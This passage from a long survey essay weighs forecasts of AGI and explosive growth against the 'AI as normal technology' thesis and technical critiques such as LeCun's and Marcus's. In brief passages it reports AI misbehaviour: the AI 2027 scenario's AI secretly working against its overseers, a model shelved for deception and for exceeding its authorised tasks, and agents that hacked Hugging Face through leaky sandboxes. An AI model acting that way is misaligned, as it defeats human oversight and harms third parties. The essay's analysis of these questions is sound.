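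Economists are much more doubtful about growth. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they gave a 14 per cent chance to a scenario of very rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for American growth in 2050 was 3.5 per cent a year, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. AI experts forecast 5.3 per cent, a rate at which an economy doubles in 13 years. Most of these forecasters therefore do not expect very capable AI to lead to explosive growth. Karnofsky claims, however, that standard growth models imply an explosion if AI *fully* automates innovation. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about whether some essential tasks would still need people.

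### How earlier forecasts have fared

Good thought someone would probably build his machine in the twentieth century, a failed prediction recorded by the website Boys Who Cried AI. In recent years, most experts have instead underestimated AI's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the experts among them expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, but systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three benchmarks, including MMLU, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

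The boldest forecasts have often been too early. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. It also lists another forecaster's estimate of a 60 per cent chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Each problem carried a million-dollar prize. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters had overestimated that year's benchmark results, though not by enough to justify much change in their views.

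Aschenbrenner's predictions have a mixed record. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* found that by mid-2026 the growth in computing power and investment had matched or exceeded his predictions. Its author did much of the grading with Claude's help. His prediction that open-weight models would fade was wrong, since they have stayed within months of the leading models. The scorecard left open his prediction of AGI by 2027.

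The AI Futures Project has compared its "AI 2027" scenario with events so far. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. By August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the figure to between 70 and 90 per cent. The project thought the scenario's early-2026 chapter on automated coding had been very accurate. But it had also expected the public to become much more concerned about AI, and China to merge its AI projects, neither of which had happened. At 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, an AI company would fully automate its coding in mid-2027.

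The team considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but at publication Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Some newspapers therefore erred in early 2026 when they reported that the team had postponed a confident prediction of AGI in 2027. Their forecasts have changed a great deal, though. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, 2027 by the end of 2022, and the end of 2030 by January 2026. In April 2026 he moved his date for automated coding more than a year earlier (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

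This record is a reason to take forecasts of rapid progress seriously, because the typical expert has underestimated what AI would be able to do. It is much weaker evidence about explosive growth, since nearly all the forecasts that can be checked so far concern AI's abilities.

### Hope and fear

People who expect a break in history disagree about whether to welcome it. Amodei's mostly hopeful 2024 essay describes a world where most diseases have been cured and billions of people have been lifted out of poverty. His "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026) gives more space to the dangers, including biological weapons and AI-backed dictatorship. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to develop the technology first and guard it closely. Karnofsky has mixed feelings. He writes that he "somewhat" wants to vomit, and that excitement is not the right reaction to living in the most important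 century.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues are more afraid. In their scenario, the company's most advanced AI appears to follow its instructions while secretly working against the people who oversee it. In one of the scenario's two endings, AI kills nearly everyone. In July 2026 they called for governments to delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, doubts that an economic boom will come first. He expects that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead".

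Many researchers are both optimistic and worried. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68 per cent thought that machines better than people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

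## The case that AI is a normal general-purpose technology

Some people expect AI to become very capable but think society will absorb it slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known statement of this view. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, coincidentally two weeks after *AI 2027*, and readers often treat the two as opposites.

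Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, which they find in both hopeful and fearful visions of the future. They describe today's AI as a tool and predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future and take decades to transform the economy, though someone could accept the description and still doubt the prediction. They also think people can and should stay in control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

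They present this as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. They also decline to look much further ahead. They say that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

### From invention to adaptation

Their prediction depends on distinguishing between inventing a technology, turning it into products and spreading those products through society. They divide the last step into early use and adaptation, making four stages. The table follows *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides based on the essay.

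| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Systems can do a task but not reliably |
| Early use | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

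Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. A model can pass the bar exam, but, as Narayanan points out, a lawyer's daily work isn't answering bar exam questions. Reliability is a separate problem. An agent that gets each step of a 50-step task right 99 per cent of the time will complete the whole task only about 60 per cent of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Narayanan thinks developers have largely used up what models can learn from the internet, so AI now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it first. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. Developers needed experience on real roads to improve the cars, but could not safely get much of it until the cars were already good.

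Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes can do serious harm. One of their examples is a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the company Epic sold to American hospitals. It did well in the company's own tests, but outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in some cases it predicted sepsis that the doctor already suspected. Hospitals have good reason to test such products slowly. Even a reliable product may have to wait for institutions to change. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which the two published in September 2025, gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

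### Electric motors in factories

The standard historical example of slow adaptation is the electric motor. The economist Paul David told its story in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990). According to *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT*, David was trying to account for Solow's complaint that computers were missing from the productivity statistics.

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another two decades to reach half. Productivity growth sped up only after that. David and the historian Gavin Wright estimated that it rose from 1.5 per cent a year between 1899 and 1914 to 5.1 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929.

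In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. The building had to be strong enough to carry the shafts, and it usually had several storeys to keep the machines near the engine. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, this brought almost no measurable gain. The large gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine has its own small motor. Owners could then remove the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines to suit the flow of materials.

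*On the Dynamo and Email* notes that this arrangement seems obvious in hindsight but took decades to arrive. David attributed the delay largely to financial reasons. An owner whose old factory still worked had little reason to scrap it, so unit drive spread first in growing industries that were building new plants. Engineers and architects also had to learn to design for unit drive, and electricity had to become cheaper.

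A firm that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps all its old procedures is like a factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. The comparison suggests that productivity gains from AI will take some time to appear. It is a poor guide to how long they will take, because factory buildings stand for decades, whereas a firm can replace software in months, and computers raised productivity sooner than electricity had.

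If adaptation matters this much, countries may be competing for the wrong goal. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that earlier technological revolutions favoured the country best able to spread a technology through its economy, which was not always the country that pioneered it. China's targets for the use of AI agents fit this theory better than a race to build AGI does.

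### The criteria for a general-purpose technology

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in the 1990s. They gave three criteria: many industries use the technology, it keeps improving, and it makes invention in those industries more productive. They called the last "innovational complementarities".

AI meets the first criterion in its range of uses. The same language model can summarise a contract, write code and comment on a diagnosis, and OpenAI's engineers have worked with the tractor maker John Deere on pesticide recommendations for farmers. The evidence for heavy use is weaker. Narayanan's slides give an early estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

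The second criterion is the easiest to judge. Models have improved every year since 2017, and the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen steeply.

There is also some evidence for the third feature, complementary inventions. AlphaFold 2 gave biologists predicted protein structures to use in their own research, and language models have made new kinds of software possible. But the most valuable complementary invention for the electric motor was a new kind of factory, and an equivalent for AI, such as a hospital or law firm designed around it, is harder to find.

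Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also explained why such inventions may come late, a problem they called "too little, too late". A hospital that works out how to use AI well makes better models more valuable, but the developer collects part of that gain. A developer that improves its model makes the hospital's experiments more valuable, but doesn't receive all the benefit. Each therefore invests less than would be best for both.

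### An invention that helps people invent

Baily, Byrne and colleagues, economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve, conclude that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and an "invention of a method of invention", which makes research itself more efficient. Their example of the latter is the compound microscope, which let scientists see things they otherwise could not.

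AI can therefore have large effects without causing a break in history. Suppose an economy grows by 2 per cent a year, half of that growth comes from research, and AI makes research 50 per cent more productive. Growth rises to 2.5 per cent. After thirty years the economy is about 16 per cent larger than it would have been without AI, which is a very large gain from one technology but far from explosive growth. Baily and colleagues add that AI's contribution to growth depends on how quickly firms adopt it, and that firms have historically taken a long time to adopt new technologies.

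The calculation assumes that research becomes more productive only once, whereas people who believe in an intelligence explosion expect this to happen repeatedly. The category also fits their view better than it first appears to, because Crafts's account of the First Industrial Revolution implies that a new method of invention has already contributed to one break in history.

### Intelligence and power

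Narayanan and Kapoor separate intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor argued that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield real power. For example, a model might be brilliant at trading stocks, but it cannot trade until someone connects it to an account. A bank can also limit its spending, monitor its trades and cut off its access. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to take up a growing share of people's jobs.

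Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more intelligence always brings much better results. Narayanan distinguishes tasks by what limits human performance. In chess the limit is computation, so machines far outperform people. In medical research the limit is often missing knowledge that has to come from experiments. In writing, he thinks the limits are intrinsic to the task. He believes most tasks are unlike chess. He and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

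Scott Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027", replied that evolution on the African savannah had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters, so machines could well surpass them. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that biology does not fix human ability, because people become better forecasters by using better data and tools, including AI. Counting these aids makes the comparison more favourable to people, but AI could then account for much of their performance.

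The distinction between intelligence and power is sound, but it offers less protection than it seems to. Letting AI make decisions without human checks may be faster or cheaper, so competition could lead companies to hand over power before anyone has shown that it is safe. An AI system might also gain access that nobody intended to give it, for instance by exploiting a software flaw. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes control as not "particularly hard", even for AI whose goals differ from its users'. GPT-6.1 Astra, the model OpenAI shelved for deception and exceeding its authorised tasks, is some evidence against this, although the company discovered the problem before release.

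### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

One way to prevent misuse is to keep dangerous AI in the hands of a few trusted developers, an approach called non-proliferation. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand misuse and accidents. Phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords, illustrate the difference. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a criminal, but an email filter can check the sender and the links.

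Narayanan argues that non-proliferation makes shocks more sudden when they come. If a few companies keep a capability to themselves for years and it then leaks, everyone else has to deal with it unprepared. He also worries that defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in governments and corporations, and he includes a free press and fair labour markets among the things that make a society resilient. Closed models lead open-weight ones by only a few months, which supports his case, because secrecy that brief cannot be the main defence.

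The two approaches can also work together, as when Anthropic temporarily restricted Claude Mythos Preview and gave defenders a head start. Resilience is less convincing as the only defence against an engineered pathogen, because a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a software update. oliviahelens thinks the two writers may be right about policy for the opposite reason, which is that AI is *not* normal and slowing down work on defences would therefore be especially dangerous.

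### Does software spread faster than motors?

People can use a chatbot without rebuilding a factory. Those who expect rapid change often point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within about two months.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that "deployment is not diffusion", meaning that people can have access to a technology without having learned to use it well. They say ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users. Almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of users were using them on any given day. They also cite American Medical Association surveys in which the share of doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 per cent between 2023 and 2024.

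They concede that instant access has probably made adoption slightly faster. In the 1990s people had to buy a computer and pay for a slow connection, whereas a new AI feature can reach hundreds of millions of people overnight. Their figure for reasoning models also shows that some barriers can be removed quickly. The use of reasoning rose dramatically after GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically in August 2025. However, this change fixed a weakness in the product and did not require users to reorganise their work.

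### Could AI do the adapting itself?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that history may be a poor guide, mainly because a sufficiently capable AI, unlike an electric motor, might be able to redesign the factory around it. Such a system could learn on the job, adjust to each organisation and solve the problems that slow its own deployment. New firms built around AI could also replace old ones that failed to adapt, much as new factories adopted unit drive before old ones did.

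theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the whole debate comes down to whether AI will eventually do everything people can do, but better. The blogger sees no reason why it couldn't, since developers can pay people to record themselves at work and train models on the recordings.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving itself. Clinical trials, for example, would still take time. They add that earlier technologies have sped up the easiest parts of many jobs, and that the remaining delays often come from regulation. In law, better tools may just help both sides produce more arguments.

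This reply is strong for medicine and law, where a regulator or court can require a slow procedure. It is weaker for software and other work that a company can reorganise without anyone's permission. It also assumes that governments will keep the slow procedures, even though rivalry between companies and countries gives them a reason to drop them.

### Is the thesis too weak to be wrong?

If electricity and the internet count as "normal" technologies, it is hard to say what would count as abnormal. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* objects that Narayanan himself describes a future that hardly seems normal, in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI. oliviahelens concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but thinks the more important question is whether AI will change what it means to be human.

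The two accept part of the criticism. In their guide, they say many readers find the thesis "almost tautological". They describe its core as the chain of causes between AI's abilities and its effects, and say it does not commit them to any particular effect. Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the thesis, they add, because it was never a prediction that AI would stop improving. This position is consistent, but it means that even spectacular technical results cannot refute the thesis.

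Their more specific predictions can be tested. If hospitals or courts reorganised themselves around AI within a few years of its becoming good enough, the prediction that this will take decades would be wrong. Another prediction would fail if AI came to outperform the best teams of human forecasters.

In 2026 they gave more weight to the possibility of a sudden change. They had argued in the guide that the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, although they admitted in a footnote that self-improvement would make the framework more likely to be wrong. In a July keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. He still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

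He also said in the keynote that AI is transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. A change that large would be a turning point in history by the definition used here, even if it took decades. He therefore disagrees with those who expect a break in history mostly about how fast the change will happen and whether people will remain in control.

In November Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation to study these questions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and strong models to remain widely available, but still think AI's effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. They now put more emphasis on removing harmful delays, and ask, for example, whether computer simulations could shorten drug testing. They also plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended AI research. In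 the first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

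## The case that the turning point is mistaken or overstated

Narayanan and Kapoor argue mainly about the speed of change, but other critics reject the idea of a turning point altogether. Some argue that language models cannot lead to general intelligence. Others argue that "AGI" has no definite meaning, and that talk of a new epoch mainly serves the companies selling it. These two arguments are independent, although people often conflate them. Language models could be a dead end even if AGI were clearly defined, and a vague definition would not prevent them from transforming the economy.

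### No model of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known technical critic. He expects machines to match human intelligence eventually, but by another route. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to pursue that route.

Yann LeCun told an audience at Brown in April that today's systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He said that almost none of the agents available now can predict the effects of their own actions. His alternative is a world model, which takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. A robot could use one to compare many possible actions before acting.

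Part of his case is a calculation comparing how much data a child and a large language model take in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in some 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large language model. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he used the comparison between child and chatbot in Paris in July. In November, IT之家 reported his view that training on written data alone will never produce human-level intelligence. The calculation is weak evidence for this view. Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, and children who are blind from birth develop normal intelligence without the visual data. Developers also train many leading models on images.

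Some evidence suggests that predicting text can produce a model of what the text describes. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found the state of the board encoded in the network's internal numbers, and when they altered those numbers, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. But Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, which makes it far simpler than an everyday setting such as a kitchen.

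LeCun now grants that language models excel at programming and mathematics. In a speech in Seoul, covered in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he attributed this to the predictability of the sequences involved. He pointed out that nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice. The mathematical results of 2026 do not refute this argument, because a proof requires no knowledge of how objects behave. The argument would fail if a robot built around a language model could learn unfamiliar household tasks about as quickly as a person. Even if LeCun is right, the definition of AGI used here covers only cognitive work, much of which people do at a desk.

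### Errors that compound

LeCun's other main argument is about length. Suppose each token has a probability ε of taking an answer irretrievably off course. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is then

*P* = (1 − ε)^*n*

Miranda calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) that *P* falls to one half after about 70 tokens if ε is 1 per cent, and after about 700 if it is 0.1 per cent. LeCun still relied on the argument in February 2026, when he and his co-authors wrote in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that the errors of autoregressive models "diverge exponentially with prediction length".

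The algebra is right, but as Miranda explains, it assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and impossible to correct. The last assumption matters most. If an answer that has gone wrong has a probability *r* of getting back on course at each step, then in a long answer the probability of being on course settles at

*r* / (ε + *r*)

With ε at 1 per cent and *r* at 10 per cent, this is 91 per cent, however long the answer is. *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes the same point about written reasoning, in which a model can produce a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one. A program that tests code or checks proofs makes recovery even more likely.

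Errors can also lead to more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes when the preceding text contained their earlier mistakes. Making the models larger did not fix this, but letting them reason before answering reduced the effect.

The argument no longer holds in general, because agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To have an even chance of finishing a task that takes 100,000 tokens, a model that could not recover from errors would need an error rate below seven per million tokens. Leading models must therefore either make very few fatal errors or correct most of their mistakes. The argument still has some force where mistakes are hard to detect or undo, as when a robot drops a glass.

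### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The transformer's fixed number of layers sets a firmer limit by capping the steps the model can do in sequence before it produces a token.

One way to find the final order of five cups after a long list of swaps is to make the swaps one at a time. It is faster to combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds still grows with the list, but a transformer's number of layers is fixed. In 2022 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that a fixed-depth transformer with realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in one pass. Tracking the cups is outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it, which most complexity theorists doubt. If they are right, no single transformer can track the cups in one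 pass for lists of every length.

Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. The model can write down the order of the cups after each swap, so each line requires only a simple change to the one before. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a transformer can handle problems like this one if the number of written steps can grow in proportion to the length of the input. If the number can grow as any polynomial of the length, the transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These theorems mean that fixed depth alone does not rule out reasoning, though they show only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them.

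### The Apple puzzle study

"The Illusion of Thinking", published in June 2025 by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested how well reasoning models use their written steps, with four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, crossing a river and stacking blocks. A simulator checked every move, so the team could see where each attempt went wrong.

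The team compared reasoning models with similar models that answered directly. On the easiest puzzles, the direct models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds failed completely on the hardest. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote less, although they had tokens to spare. Giving them a step-by-step method for the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

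Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, suggested that the study might be a "knockout blow" to language models. He has argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well to cases like their training examples but unreliably beyond them. In a 1998 experiment he trained a network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. It failed on odd numbers because it had never needed to produce a 1 as the last digit.

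Alex Lawsen replied to the Apple team in a paper that listed the AI model Claude Opus as a co-author. He pointed out that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the study marked models down for not solving them. He also argued that the longest answers would not fit within the token limit, and that models did well when asked for a short program that generates the moves. The first criticism is correct, but the token limit explains little of the failure. A Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens at ten a move, well under the limit of 64,000. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that success on the puzzle fell to zero soon after five or six disks.

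A small, steady error rate better explains much of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99 per cent of the time will solve a Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) in 73 per cent of attempts, eight disks (255 moves) in 8 per cent and ten disks almost never. But this does not explain why one model that could reliably solve the 31-move puzzle failed on a river crossing of 11 moves. Marcus's claim about familiar and unfamiliar problems fits that result better.

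*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* shows how far the error rate can fall. Its system completed the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It treated each move as a separate task, so that old mistakes could not mislead the model. *LEAD* (2026) describes a similar method, in which the model receives only the current position and returns one move and the next position. The million-step system also took repeated samples for each move until one answer led by a set number of votes. If a sample is right 99 per cent of the time, errors are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, a lead of *k* votes gives an error rate of

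1 / (1 + 99^*k*)

Requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34 per cent chance of finishing a million moves without an error, and requiring four raises it to about 99 per cent. But people had broken the problem down and supplied the strategy, so the result shows only that models can carry out a long plan they are given.

The strongest version of Marcus's claim, that neural networks cannot go beyond familiar patterns, was refuted in 2026, when AI systems settled famous open problems in mathematics. His claim about reliability still holds, because a system that can prove a new theorem can also make an elementary mistake in an ordinary job. Marcus also argued in 2025 that reasoning models owed much of their success to running conventional programs, which he said supported his long-standing case for combining neural networks with explicit rules. He may well be right, but this is a weak argument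 against a turning point if a transformer writes the programs.

### Learning from experience, and learning efficiently

Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning and wrote "The Bitter Lesson", an essay about the power of general methods that use more computation. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025 that language models imitate what people say instead of learning from what happens when they act. A new employee gets better at the job over several months, but an AI model's parameters normally stay the same however many people use it. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) describes deployed models as learning "essentially nothing", because engineers do the learning for them by collecting new data and retraining them. The paper proposes a system that would learn by both observing and acting, and switch between the two by itself.

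Training by trial and error is already a form of learning from experience. In a 2025 essay with David Silver, Sutton himself praised AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. One worry that Dupoux and colleagues list, that models cannot learn anything beyond existing human knowledge, is therefore out of date. But the claim about learning after release still holds. An agent can keep notes about a job, but notes are a poor substitute for practice. Test scores don't show whether models can learn this way, because most tests are short and use a finished model. A better test would be whether a model improved steadily in one job for months without its developer retraining it.

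François Chollet's objection rests on his 2019 definition of intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", which accounts for a system's prior knowledge and practice. If two pupils get the same mark in Latin, one after a month and the other after ten years, the first is the better learner. By this standard, a high score after training on trillions of tokens shows skill but is little evidence of intelligence. Chollet's ARC tests therefore use puzzles that are new to the player and easy for most people. In December 2024 he accepted that OpenAI's o3 could adapt to such puzzles, though at great expense. The 2026 version of ARC puts players in small games without instructions and compares how many actions people and machines need.

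Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can design tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. New theorems produced by AI do not settle whether it has arrived, because the systems that produced them had enormous amounts of training. But efficiency in learning may matter less to the economy than to science, because a company that spends heavily to teach a model one skill can then copy the model as often as it likes.

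### Does "AGI" name anything?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the idea of general intelligence is incoherent. They first argue that people are not general. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is great at chess only by human standards, since any good chess program beats him. They then cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. They conclude that no system can meet a definition that demands competence at everything, while a definition that covers only human tasks is not general. They would replace AGI with a goal based on how quickly a system can learn useful tasks.

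Demis Hassabis replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains can in principle learn anything computable. A simpler answer is that "most cognitive work" is a limited set of tasks, and a system can do them whether or not we call it "general".

Milton Mueller's article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, finds three fallacies behind the term. The first is that a machine's intelligence could be unlimited in scope, whereas real systems are built and trained for particular purposes. The second is that machines have desires of their own, such as a wish to survive. The third is that superior calculation would give a machine unlimited power over the physical world. Mueller concludes that fear of AGI distracts governments from regulating particular uses of digital technology.

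These points count more against some stories about superintelligence than against AGI itself, since software could do most office work without desires or unlimited power. An agent can also cause harm without desires. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done exactly what they were asked and that their "sandboxes", the closed environments meant to contain them, were leaky. If so, Mueller is right about desires, but the agents still did real harm.

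In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues against the term "AI" as well as "AGI". She traces "AI" to a 1955 grant proposal, where it was a label to attract money for a mixture of projects. She argues that it still covers unrelated tools, such as chess programs, translation software and protein models, and that the shared name suggests a single machine that can learn anything. Chatbots strengthen this impression. To understand language, people have to imagine what its author meant, so they imagine a mind behind a chatbot's text too. Joseph Weizenbaum saw this happen in the 1960s, when users confided in ELIZA, a simple program that turned their statements into questions. According to Bender, companies use the illusion to sell other systems, while the label hides the low-paid people who prepare the data and blurs who is responsible for decisions. Her example is Albania,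 which named a chatbot as a minister to decide on public contracts.

Her points about labour and responsibility do not depend on how capable AI is, so no test result can overturn them. The claim that these are all separate, purpose-built systems is less true than it was. It holds for AlphaFold, but one language model can now translate, write code and describe a photograph. The results of 2026 also weaken her description of AI as a "parlor trick", because the trick depends on a person imagining a mind behind the words, and a program can check a proof without doing that.

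A vague term can still refer to a real change. Historians disagree about when the Industrial Revolution began and what it included, but few doubt that it happened. Vagueness does, however, make claims about AGI hard to test. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) put the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero. Less than three months later, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) disputed a commentary in *Nature* that said AGI had already arrived. Lindsay meant a system that surpasses people in every area of thought, while the commentary's definition required only the breadth and depth expected of a person.

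### Who gains from talk of an epoch

*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) opens with the January 2025 event where OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced a huge investment in data centres and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son promised that AGI was coming "very, very soon". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes such promises as central to attracting investment. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that warnings of disaster serve the same companies. On this account, the warnings make AI's builders look like indispensable guardians, make ordinary measures of profit seem irrelevant, and lead governments to worry about future machines instead of present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. Lindsay suspects that the leading firms favour safety rules partly because the rules make it harder for new competitors to enter the market.

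LeCun agrees that the warnings are harmful but disagrees that they work as marketing. He told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Some people who give such warnings also have little to sell. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, are deeply concerned, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely.

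People who stand to gain from a claim can still be right about it, as railway promoters were about the importance of railways. The critics have interests too, since LeCun has raised money for a rival approach and Hanna and Bender have written a book, *The AI Con*. A chief executive's financial interest is a good reason to discount a forecast that nobody can check yet, but a much weaker reason to doubt a working program or a computer-checked proof, which outsiders can examine.

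## Was it the architecture or the computing power?

People who agree that machine learning changed after 2017 disagree about why. The transformer arrived shortly before companies began to spend far more on computing power, so it may have made the later progress possible, or it may just have been the design in use when spending rose. If computing power caused most of the progress, another design could replace the transformer without much disruption, but if the transformer was the main cause, further progress may depend on someone inventing an equally good design.

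### The case for computing power

In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Sutton argues that across seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use ever more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The computer that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied mainly on searching huge numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Sutton finds the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but as computers get cheaper it adds less and can get in the way. On this view, the transformer succeeded because it has little built-in knowledge and can make use of a lot of computation, and some other general method might have done much the same.

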